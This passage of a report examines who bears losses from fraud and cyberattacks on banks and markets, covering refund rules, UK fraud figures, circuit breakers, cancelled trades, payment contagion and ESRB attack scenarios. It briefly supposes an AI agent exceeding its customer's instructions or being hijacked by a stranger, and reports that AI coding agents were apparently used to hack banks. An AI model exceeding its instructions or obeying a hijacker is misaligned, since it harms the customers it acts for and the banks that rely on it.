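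The table shows who would probably bear the loss in each case if the money cannot be recovered and the customer reports the loss promptly. The column for American businesses covers only wires where the bank followed a reasonable security procedure.

| Case | US consumer | US business | EU consumer | UK consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen login | Bank, except up to $50 | Business, unless it can prove the leak was not on its side | Bank, unless it proves gross negligence | Bank, unless it proves gross negligence |
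| An imitated voice persuades the customer to pay | Customer | Business | Customer (under the new rules, the bank if the caller posed as the bank) | Both banks, up to £85,000 |
| The customer's agent exceeds its instructions | Probably the customer | Probably the business | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| A stranger hijacks the customer's agent | Unsettled | Probably the business | Unsettled | Unsettled |

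Ana could also bring a claim against the company that made the agent. Participants at a symposium held by the Consumer Bankers Association doubted that many consumers would succeed with such small claims, because legal costs are high and providers' terms often rule out class actions. She would be better protected if the agent had paid by credit or debit card, since the big American card networks promise that cardholders won't be liable for unauthorised payments and let them dispute some purchases. Even then, the card company might argue that she had authorised the agent.

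### What deposit insurance covers

Deposit insurance would not repay Ana for the theft, because it pays customers only when a bank fails. The limit is $250,000 in the United States, €100,000 in the EU and £120,000 in Britain. The Australian scheme that Walsh mentioned works the same way, so his readers rely on the refund rules for protection against theft. Banks buy private crime insurance to protect themselves, but it does not directly protect customers.

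Both kinds of protection matter if an attack is so costly that the bank fails. Suppose North collapsed on the afternoon of the theft. Its ledger would show that it owed Ana 3,500, and the insurer would start from that figure. To get the other 6,000, she would have to prove that North owed her a refund, which would be harder if the attack had also damaged North's records.

### How much victims lose and get back

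Britain's figures are unusually good because its banks report both losses and refunds. The 2025 figures come from the banks' trade association, UK Finance (2026), Seers's Reuters report on authorised losses (2026), and Frontier Economics. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

| Type of fraud in Britain | Period | Lost | Refunded |
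|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | 2025 | £703m | Almost all |
| Authorised push payment | 2025 | £576.4m | £354.3m (61%) |
| Unauthorised | First half of 2026 | £343.5m | – |
| Authorised push payment | First half of 2026 | £316m | £205.7m (65%) |

Victims of authorised fraud bore about £110 million of their losses in the first half of 2026. Total losses from authorised fraud were 22% higher than a year earlier, while unauthorised losses fell by 2%. This shift is bad for customers because the law protects them less when they send the money themselves.

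None of these figures shows how much of the fraud involved AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) reports that UK Finance believes AI has created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, but UK Finance gives no separate total for AI-related fraud. The FBI counts AI-related losses separately, but its figures do not show how much victims got back.

### Careful banks or careless customers?

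Making banks pay gives them a reason to prevent fraud. It may also give customers less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Britain's scheme is the best available test of both effects.

Frontier Economics estimated that scams over Faster Payments cost about 21% less in the first year of the scheme than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration. The five firms with the highest rates of scam money received, relative to their total payments, cut those rates by 52–94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by no more than 23%, and some made no progress. This pattern is consistent with the new liability making receiving banks more careful, since they previously had little to lose. But unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, and Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison because the rule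 applied to every firm at once.

UK Finance (2026) disputes the fall, since its own figures showed a 19% rise in 2025. Much of the disagreement arises because Frontier counted scams when they happened, while UK Finance counted them when banks closed the claims. Victims of investment fraud may take more than a year to realise what has happened, so a claim closed in 2025 could concern a scam from before the scheme. Frontier's main estimate, however, leaves out scams that victims took more than six months to report.

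The newest figures are less favourable to the scheme. The number of cases rose by 25% in the first half of 2026. About 69% were purchase scams, which victims tend to notice when the goods fail to arrive, so reporting delays cannot easily explain the rise. Some fraud may also have moved to places the scheme does not cover. Frontier found that consumers' losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, which would cancel more than half of the £73 million saving. There is good evidence that banks improved their controls, but only weak evidence that Britain now has less fraud. Krupena told Payment Expert that the country had built "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system", which seems too harsh on the banks' controls but may be right about the level of fraud.

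There is little sign that customers have become careless. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the scheme existed, and people are unlikely to take more risks because of a refund they have never heard of. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, but this is weaker evidence, since banks told Frontier that the standard was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. Reimbursed victims also say they feel more vigilant, according to FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, though people may not describe their own caution accurately. Carelessness could still increase as more customers learn about the scheme.

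Banks argue that technology companies should pay too. Business Quarter reports that 58% of authorised fraud cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16% through telecommunications networks. Banks would benefit from sharing the bill, but a company that can prevent fraud does have more reason to do so if it bears some of the loss. The same argument justified charging receiving banks, and it would also apply to companies that make AI agents, because they can do far more than Ana or North to stop an agent from being hijacked. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the British scheme for December 2026.

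## Trading halts and cancelled trades

Refund rules cover money that leaves Ana's account. Suppose she also owns 100 shares worth $50 each, and an attacker drives the price down to $40. She still has all 100 shares and her broker's records are correct, so nobody owes her a refund. If the price recovers by the afternoon, she has lost nothing, unless she sold in the meantime.

Exchanges use circuit breakers to stop people from trading at such prices. A trading halt does not stop bank transfers, so closing the New York Stock Exchange at 10:00 would not have delayed the thief's transfer of 6,000.

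### How an attack reaches share prices

In 2025, criminals used stolen passwords to take over thousands of brokerage accounts in Japan. They typically sold the victims' shares and used the proceeds to buy obscure stocks, driving up their prices to the benefit of anyone who already held them. By the end of May, Japan's financial regulator had counted more than ¥500 billion of unauthorised trades. The criminals did not need to withdraw money from the accounts, so withdrawal controls were little help. Large brokers later agreed to cover at least part of the losses.

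False news can move the whole market. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell by about 1%, which cut the companies' combined value by roughly $136 billion. The index recovered within minutes, after AP and the White House denied the story, but anyone who had sold before then was left with the lower price.

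On 7 April 2025, a false report that the American government was considering a 90-day pause in its new tariffs swung the S&P 500 from a steep loss to a gain of more than 3%. The index fell back once the White House denied the report, and people who had bought near the top lost money. American market-wide halts apply only to falls, so they would not have protected these buyers however far the index had risen.

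Faulty trading software can also move prices without any attacker, as it did at the broker Knight Capital in 2012.

### Halting the whole market

American exchanges stop all share trading if the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. The SEC's guide for investors, *Stock market circuit breakers*, gives the three thresholds. If the index closed at 6,000 the day before, they work like this:

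| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the 4 p.m. close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. A drop the size of the one that followed the fake AP story, about 1%, would take the index from 6,000 to about 5,940, far short of the 7% fall that triggers the first halt.

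Exchanges have changed these thresholds several times, usually because the old ones had just performed badly. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote at the SEC's request, describes the history. The first circuit breakers followed the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. In October 1997 they closed the market after a fall of only about 7%, and SEC staff considered the closure unnecessary. The exchanges then raised the first threshold to 10%, which was too high to halt trading during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

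That afternoon the Dow fell by about 9%, short of the 10% that could trigger a halt, and rebounded within minutes. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules did not allow a halt for a fall of that size after 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32. The only automatic pause that helped was in futures, contracts that let people bet on a stock index. At about 2:45, software at the futures exchange CME stopped trading in the main S&P 500 contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterwards. The exchanges later adopted the present thresholds and extended the hours in which the first two apply.

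These thresholds had their first real use in March 2020, as Covid spread.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The related markets were slower. CME's staff stopped futures trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, long enough for trading programs to do a great deal, and some 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began.

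The March 2020 halts are weaker evidence of how well a halt would work in an attack. The pandemic was real, so there was no false news to correct during the fifteen-minute pauses. A halt should be more useful against a hoax, because somebody can refute it before trading resumes. But the best-known hoaxes have moved the index by much less than the 7% fall that triggers a halt.

### Price bands for single shares

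Since 2013, American exchanges have also set a price band for each share. The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD ("limit up-limit down") Plan Operating Committee, which represents the exchanges, describes how the band is based on the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5% either side of that average, so if Ana's shares have averaged $50, nobody can trade them below $47.50 or above $52.50. For most smaller companies' shares it extends 10%, with wider bands for very cheap shares.

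If sellers push the best offer down to $47.50 and it stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. If the offer recovers sooner, trading continues. Because the band follows the average, it limits only how fast the price can fall, so Ana could still lose much more than 5% over an afternoon.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 10,763 of these pauses in 2025, about 43 per trading day and 22% more than in 2024. Roughly 65% were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more. In Japan, too, the hijackers favoured shares that few people traded. A pause stops an unusual price move whether it comes from a takeover bid, a software fault or a hijacked account, but identifying the cause takes much longer than five minutes.

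Until now the bands applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that major American exchanges would begin trading through the night at 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026 and close for only an hour each weekday. Private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up just 0.8% of all trading between April and June. With so few buyers and sellers, a fairly small order can move a price a long way.

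The protections are looser at night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) bases the overnight price band on two prices, the official close and the last ordinary trade up to 7:45 p.m. The band runs from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one. If Ana's share closed at $50 and bad news took it to $45 by 7:45, it could trade between $36 (28% below the close) and $60 until 4 a.m. Trading does not pause automatically if the price reaches either limit. The exchange that lists the share can choose to halt it, and the halt then lasts for the rest of the night.

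There is no coordinated market-wide halt at night either, as the trading firm Optiver pointed out in *Market-wide circuit breakers*. However, CME stops the main index futures from falling more than 7% overnight.

*Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (Clancy, 2026) reports that participants in an SEC roundtable feared a proposed overnight price band would be too tight and could leave shares trading at unrealistic prices. For example, if a company's factory burned down at midnight and its shares lost half their value, a 20% limit would keep the price from falling that far until morning. The exchanges regard the present band as a first step and plan to propose a permanent one once they have data.

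Europe relies on halts in individual shares. Optiver's *5 things you should know about* notes that Europe has no equivalent of the American market-wide circuit breaker. European Union law requires each exchange to be able to halt or restrict trading when a price moves significantly, but lets exchanges set their own thresholds. A 2024 revision required the EU's securities regulator to draft common principles for setting those thresholds.

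### Which trades exchanges cancel

Cancelling a share trade is easier than recalling a payment. The exchange knows the brokers on both sides, they have agreed to its rules, and in the United States the money and shares normally change hands on the next business day. Exchanges cancel trades sparingly, but they have a few hours in which they can do so, whereas North Bank could not recall its payment once it had settled.

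During the flash crash, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Trading firms had posted these prices as placeholder quotes to meet a formal duty to quote, and never expected anyone to accept them. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, cancelled the worst trades. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. They let many other trades at very bad prices stand.

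Suppose Ana's shares were at $50 each at 2:40, and her broker had a standing order to sell them if the price dropped. If the order went through at $19, down 62%, the exchange cancelled the sale and she got her shares back. If it went through at $21, down 58%, the sale stood, and she had no remedy for receiving $29 a share less than the price minutes earlier.

Cancelling trades hurts people too, which is a reason for a 60% cut-off even though it seems harsh. Suppose a trader bought Ana's 100 shares at $19 and sold them for $48 ten minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the first trade, he has sold 100 shares he no longer owns. He has to buy replacements at about $48, and his $2,900 profit disappears. A trader who expects this will hesitate to buy in the next crash, when buyers are most needed.

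The exchanges were just as strict with Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, Knight switched on new trading software without updating one of its eight servers. In about 45 minutes, old code on that server turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Under the rules adopted after the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. The other trades stood. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue by investors within days.

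Every trade accurately reflected an order that Knight had sent, and no thief was involved. An AI agent that misunderstood its instructions and traded wildly would look much the same to an exchange.

Since 2022, American exchanges have generally let a trade stand if it took place inside the share's price band during regular hours. A broker who wants the exchange to review any other trade normally has 30 minutes to ask. The bands should prevent penny trades, so fewer trades need to be cancelled, but investors also have less chance of undoing a trade made at a merely bad price. If a hoax led Ana to sell at $48, the sale would be final even if somebody exposed the hoax ten minutes later.

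### Checks on orders before they reach the exchange

Blocking Knight's orders would have been far better than disputing the trades afterwards. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC found Knight's controls inadequate and fined it $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule.

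European Union law has similar requirements for firms that trade by algorithm, including a "kill" function that cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. They partly worked on 2 May 2022, when a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Some European indices dropped sharply for a few minutes. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

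Citigroup's controls and the trader's own cancellation together stopped more than 99% of the order's value, but the amount sold was still 24 times what the trader intended. Pre-trade limits are probably the best of these defences against a malfunctioning agent, because they work in fractions of a second and leave no trades to undo. They are much weaker against hijacked accounts. If ten thousand hijacked accounts each tried to buy $5,000 of the same obscure share, the orders would total $50 million, but each one could look normal.

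### Do halts calm a market?

A halt gives people time to check the news and gives buyers time to come forward, but it also prevents anyone from selling. Suppose Ana needs to sell her shares today to pay the deposit on a flat. With the index down 6.5%, she may sell immediately because she fears a halt will stop her, even if she would otherwise have waited. If enough people reason like this, their sales push the index down to the level that triggers a halt. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

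Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) make the most developed case that the effect is real in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. They modelled a market mathematically with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, the breaker lowered prices overall, and volatility rose steeply as the market neared the threshold. They then examined trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that as the market neared a halt, volatility and trading volume rose and further sharp falls became more likely, much as the model predicted.

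A circuit breaker's effect is easier to isolate in a model than in trading data, because researchers can remove the breaker from the model and see what changes. A real market close to a 7% loss would probably be volatile even without a threshold.

The MWCB Working Group reached the opposite conclusion about March 2020. It found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%, partly because the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. This is a poor argument because the magnet effect concerns the rush before a halt, not prices afterwards. Better evidence comes from 16 March, when the index fell by 12.2% but did not reach 13%, though this is only a single day's data.

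The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, looked more directly at what traders did just before the March 2020 halts. It found that they tended to hold back from aggressive trading, which is hard to reconcile with a panic to get out, and that selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Exchanges and the trading firms that advised the working group have an interest in showing that the exchanges' safeguards work, but the analysis could still be right.

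*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also studied the same halts, using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. Prices became more volatile immediately after trading reopened, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and buyers came back for the shares that had fallen most. The study concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

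The clearest failure was in China, which in January 2016 introduced a 15-minute halt when the market fell 5% and a closure for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities immediately abandoned the system. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the discovery of realistic prices. The thresholds were so close together that anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second.

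Hui Chen, one of the researchers behind the model, thinks China's thresholds were too tight for such a volatile market. He also says in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the American market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction in March 2020 and would probably have been fine without the halts. He wants regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading as well as watch the price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, similarly argues that a halt triggered by volatility would attract prices less strongly than one triggered by a set price.

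The evidence supports brief halts at widely spaced thresholds, but it doesn't cover the longest halt, where the danger should be greatest. A 20% fall would close the American market until the next day, so traders would have a much stronger incentive to sell beforehand than they would before a 15-minute pause. No fall has ever triggered that rule, and the working group declined to draw a conclusion about it.

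### If similar AI systems all decide to sell

In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) advised regulators and exchanges to consider whether AI-driven trading called for new circuit breakers or changes to existing ones. It also suggested reviewing margin rules, which set how much money traders must deposit to cover possible losses. It gave the speed of AI-driven trading as one reason, noting that AI-driven investment funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while most comparable funds took more than a year.

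Regulators do not appear to have acted on this advice. The overnight bands, the main American change since then, are a response to longer trading hours. The LULD Plan Operating Committee saw no need to recalibrate the daytime bands after reviewing 2025.

Jón Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue in an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that AI could make financial crises much faster. In a crisis, financial firms stop trying to maximise profit and try to survive. Each has to decide whether to sell and withdraw its money or to stay. If the shock is mild, a firm does best to stay and perhaps buy at low prices. If a real crisis is coming, the first to sell get the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. The right choice therefore depends largely on what other firms will do.

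AI systems can make that judgement in seconds. Many firms also buy their systems from the same few suppliers, which train them on overlapping data for similar purposes, so the systems may reach the same answer at almost the same moment. Each can then treat the others' sales as confirmation. Danielsson and Uthemann expect calmer markets on ordinary days but a higher risk of extreme moves, with crises that once took days or weeks unfolding in minutes or hours.

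A 15-minute halt gives people time to think, but it may not help much if trading programs are all set to sell, because their calculations could give the same result after the pause. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, adds that authorities could not safely switch off the AI systems, because firms would depend on them to function and a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevented.

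Danielsson's alternative is for central banks to commit in advance to lending or buying when prices fall by a stated amount, although they usually prefer to keep such plans vague. Investors who expect a trading halt have a reason to sell before it stops them, whereas a promise of support should give them a reason to wait for a buyer. Danielsson accepts that firms might exploit a badly designed promise.

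The main empirical reply comes from Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, two Federal Reserve economists who in 2025 put large language models through laboratory experiments previously used to study herding among human traders. The models relied more on their own information and copied the market less than people had. This suggests that AI might cause fewer bubbles and panics. But the models did herd when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit in situations where herding was profitable.

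That exception fits Danielsson's argument well, since he expects AI systems to run only when running is the best choice. The experiments also gave each model separate private information, whereas he worries that real systems will share the same data. However, he has no example of an AI-driven crisis, and human traders produced the crash of 1987 with much simpler programs. The speed he describes is plausible, but it is much less certain that firms will use systems similar enough to act as one, and a firm that wanted to avoid acting like the others could choose a different supplier.

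### Halting payments and withdrawals

Payments have no standard circuit breaker, which would automatically stop them for everyone at a set threshold. Banks can hold a single suspicious payment, and the operator of a payment system can usually suspend a member bank.

Brazil has come closest, by limiting the size of transfers. Since 2021 its instant payment system, Pix, has had a default cap of 1,000 reais on transfers between individuals at night, which the central bank introduced after a rise in kidnappings for ransom. In September 2025, after hackers had stolen large sums through technology suppliers, the central bank capped transfers at 15,000 reais for institutions that connect to Pix through such suppliers and for some unlicensed institutions. Caps resemble price bands more than halts, because transfers within the limit can continue.

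Halting all payments would mostly delay honest ones. If the bank in the earlier calculations handled its 10 million daily payments evenly through the day, a 15-minute halt would delay about 104,000 of them, of which about 10 would be fraudulent. Even with ten times as much fraud, the halt would delay about a thousand honest payments for each fraudulent one. Someone would also have to identify the fraudulent payments before the bank reopened, or those payments would go through 15 minutes late.

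Choosing a trigger would be difficult too. A share market has a single index that everyone can watch, but payments have no equivalent. A sudden rise in transfers to new accounts might mean an attack, or it might be ordinary end-of-month payments. And while an investor who cannot sell for 15 minutes can usually wait, a missed payment may break a contract or leave a shop unable to pay for a delivery. The halt would also have to cover several banks. If North alone had stopped payments at 10:01, the stolen money would already have been at South, where the thief could transfer it again.

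Governments have halted withdrawals from whole banking systems, though only in emergencies. President Roosevelt closed every American bank in March 1933 and began reopening them a week later. Greece closed its banks for three weeks in the summer of 2015 and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. It lifted its last restrictions in 2019. European authorities can also suspend payments by a single failing bank, normally until the end of the next business day.

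These measures stop money from leaving, but they also leave wages unpaid and prevent people from reaching their savings. They are hard to make automatic for the same reason that the American market's 20% rule is worrying. If customers knew that their bank would stop withdrawals once it had lost 10% of its deposits, they would have good reason to withdraw their money before it had lost 5%.

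## Attacks on many banks at once: speed, shared suppliers and public confidence

So far only North Bank has been attacked, and the other banks could all confirm payments, return stolen money and look after their own customers. The claim that an attack can be undone also has to hold when attackers hit many banks at once.

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike thinks a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. If that is right, breaking into several banks no longer takes a large team.

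### One flaw, many victims

Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of a serious break-in each month. If the chances are independent, attackers break into an average of one bank a month, and the chance of ten or more break-ins in the same month is less than one in ten million. Now suppose all 100 banks run the same program, and each month there is a 1% chance that attackers find a way through it. The average is still one bank a month, but there are no break-ins in 99 months out of 100, and in the other month attackers can break into every bank.

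Real banks fall somewhere between these cases. The BIS points out that they depend on long chains of commercial and open source software and on outside suppliers. The ESRB adds that banks often use the same or very similar technology. European law requires most of them to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the register may leave out the suppliers' own suppliers.

Outside providers were involved in about 20% of the major cyber incidents at euro-area banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). In March 2020, Finastra, which sells payment services to banks, disconnected its servers after an apparent ransomware attack, and some of its customers lost access to payments. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) mention this case in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, but they also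 give an argument for sharing suppliers, which is that a specialist serving hundreds of small banks can afford better security than any of them could buy alone. Sharing a supplier may therefore make break-ins less frequent but the worst one much larger.

The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) calls the damage a single breach can do its "blast radius", and treats a growing blast radius as the main threat to financial stability.

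Banks also share the people who would repair the damage. Suppose a specialist firm can rebuild five banks' systems at a time and needs a week for each group. If only North calls, its systems are running again in a week. If 40 banks call on the same morning, the last group waits seven weeks for work to begin. Each bank's recovery plan could still have passed its test, because supervisors usually test a plan as if the bank were the only one calling.

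### When one bank stops paying

An attack on one bank can harm others. In the netting example, North owes South 90 million, South owes Harbour 80 million and Harbour owes North 70 million. This time the three banks settle each payment separately, and each starts the day with 100 million in reserves. An attack leaves North able to receive payments but unable to send them.

| End of day, in millions | North's reserves | South's reserves | Harbour's reserves | Payments made |
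|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 80 | 110 | 110 | 240 |
| North cannot send | 170 | 20 | 110 | 150 |
| South also holds back | 170 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Harbour holds back too | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

When North receives payments but cannot send them, it builds up reserves that the other banks were counting on, and South ends the day with 90 million less than it expected. South can protect itself by holding back its own payment, but that leaves Harbour short. If Harbour does the same, every bank still has its 100 million, but none of the 240 million in wages, invoices and rent has been paid, even though each bank acted prudently.

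Something similar happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which damaged banks' buildings and communications in lower Manhattan. Some banks could not send payments, and the usual coordination between banks broke down.

### The New York Fed study

Eisenbach and colleagues estimated how far such a shortage would spread among real banks. They used 2018 records from Fedwire, which carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day, and each bank's end-of-day reserves. The five most active banks sent close to half of the total. For each day of the year, the researchers deleted every payment one of those five had sent, kept the rest and recalculated every bank's reserves.

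They counted a bank as impaired if its recalculated reserves fell more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days. The standard deviation measures how much a figure usually varies. A bank whose reserves averaged $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $0.5 billion, would count as impaired below $9 billion.

On average, losing one large bank's payments for a day impaired only 6% of banks. But most of the payments run between big banks, so the impaired banks held 38% of all bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. The harm would be greater in places such as Ohio, which relies heavily on a few large banks. There, the impaired banks made up 53% of the local banking sector.

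The 38% includes banks that could still make many payments. A bank that usually has $10 billion in reserves counts as impaired when it is down to $8.9 billion. The results for a longer attack are more worrying, because by the fifth day 37% of banks would have run out of reserves. Bringing the impaired banks up to the threshold would have taken $122 billion on the first day and about $1 trillion by the fifth.

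The researchers then let banks react by stopping payments for the rest of the day once the gap between what they had paid out and what they had received grew wider than at any moment in 2018. This barely changed the number of impaired banks because, as the table above suggests, a bank that holds back payments protects itself but hurts another. But the unattacked banks withheld payments worth, on average, about three-quarters of a day's American GDP. Including the attacked bank's own missing payments, the total was more than two and a half times daily GDP.

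Another scenario was a failure at a supplier that served several large and medium-sized banks. When none of its clients could send payments, the average impact rose to 60% of bank assets.

The study assumes that the attack has already succeeded, so it does not estimate how likely that is. It also assumes a complete stop to outgoing payments, which is extreme, and its basic version leaves out any rescue by the central bank. Other omissions make the results too mild. Nobody in the model withdraws deposits, and the researchers could not tell what the payments were for, so they could not estimate the harm to people waiting for wages or a house sale.

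In later work, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) found that the same attack would have done about 50% more damage in February and March 2020, as Covid arrived, than in the rest of that year. The estimate fell in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve was supplying large sums to the markets. This is encouraging, since a central bank can create reserves faster than any attacker can tie them up. However, extra reserves would only help the other banks keep making payments. If the attack had also corrupted North's records, North would still not know which customers' payments to send.

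### Worried customers

Suppose North has 1 billion in deposits and 100 million in reserves, with most of the rest in loans that it cannot call in quickly. If customers move 12% of their deposits elsewhere in one morning, North needs 120 million. It could run short even if it is healthy, and its customers can now move their money from their phones.

An attack that shuts a bank down may partly protect it from this kind of run, because customers who cannot withdraw gain nothing by trying to be first. The danger is greater at banks that are still working, whose customers may wonder whether theirs is next. Ana might reasonably move some money even if she trusts North completely and knows that deposit insurance covers her, because the insurance wouldn't give her money for groceries during a week-long outage.

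The ESRB worries that repeated or simultaneous disruptions, even short ones, could make the whole system look fragile and lead people to send their money abroad. An attacker could encourage this with false reports, without breaking into every bank named in them.

A central bank can usually stop such a run by lending to the bank with its loans as collateral. That is harder after an integrity attack, because the central bank needs reliable records of those loans. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that authorities might have to declare a bank holiday to give banks time to recover their systems. They also suggest that officials could publicly identify the affected banks or certify that certain key banks are unaffected. Certification would calm people only if it was correct, and a supervisor who vouched for a bank within hours would be taking a serious risk, because an intruder can stay hidden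 for months.

### Hours instead of weeks to repair a flaw

When researchers find a serious flaw in a program, they usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a repair, often as long as 90 days. Attackers have then needed more time to turn the published flaw into a working attack. Banks built their routines around these delays. In its July 2026 note, the ESRB warns that the newest models can shorten the whole sequence to much less than a day. The repair itself can help an attacker by revealing where the flaw was.

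Suppose North takes five days to test and install a repair. That was quick enough when attackers needed three weeks. If they need only six hours, North is exposed for 114 hours each time. It could cut its work to 12 hours and its exposure to six, but only by testing less. Suppose it installs 200 repairs a year, and hasty testing raises the chance of a repair crashing its payment system from 0.1% to 1%. North can then expect two such crashes a year instead of one every five years.

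In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, though no attacker was involved. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion.

A bank faces a similar choice once an intruder gets in. It can let software disconnect the affected systems immediately, which may halt services over a false alarm, or it can wait for a person to investigate, which gives the intruder more time. The ESRB mentions this choice only in a footnote, but it may be the harder problem. To other banks, a bank that has disconnected its own payment system looks like the attacked bank in the New York Fed study, because it still receives reserves but sends none out. If several large banks used the same defensive software and it raised the same false alarm at all of them, they could cause a crisis without an attack.

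In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to bank chief executives, the European Central Bank's chief supervisor, Claudia Buch (2026), advises them to divide their networks into segments. This would make this choice easier, because a bank could disconnect one segment and keep the others running.

### The Risk Board's three hypothetical scenarios

The ESRB ends its note with three invented stories about how AI-driven attacks might develop. It assigns them no probabilities and does not offer them as forecasts.

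| Hypothetical scenario | Attackers | Targets | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual erosion of trust | Criminal groups and state-linked hackers who want money | Smaller banks, other financial firms, cryptocurrency firms | One bank fails, some cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt, and savers move to larger banks |
| Intelligence gathering | Spies from the most capable states | Large EU banks and financial authorities | The system keeps working, but EU banks lose secrets and business to foreign rivals |
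| Coordinated disruption | States with somewhat weaker cyber forces | Payment, clearing and settlement systems, and the most important banks | Severe damage, both immediate and lasting |

The first scenario is the closest to what has happened so far. In it, banks mostly suffer small losses, but customers leave the smaller ones anyway. This is plausible because customers like Ana cannot judge a bank's security and may take size as a sign of it. Ratings agencies then downgrade the smaller banks, which drives away more money.

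The third scenario is much worse, but a lot would have to go wrong at once. A hostile state gets a powerful model, intelligence services wrongly conclude that the state will use it mainly against military and energy targets, and a disinformation campaign begins alongside the attack. The attackers also leak the model to criminals, who join in.

None of the stories involves someone quietly altering the balances at a large bank, which is strange because that damage would be particularly hard for a bank to repair. In the second story, spies spend months inside most of the large banks, and the banks dismiss the anomalies they notice as system noise. Intruders with such access might be able to change records as well as read them.

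### Do banks need new defences or faster ones?

The ESRB judges that "no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists" for this increase in risk. No framework has ever made banks fully safe from attack, but the stronger implication is that banks cannot solve the problem one at a time. North can repair its own systems quickly, but it has to wait for its suppliers to repair theirs, and some open source programs depend on people who cannot fix flaws as fast as AI finds them.

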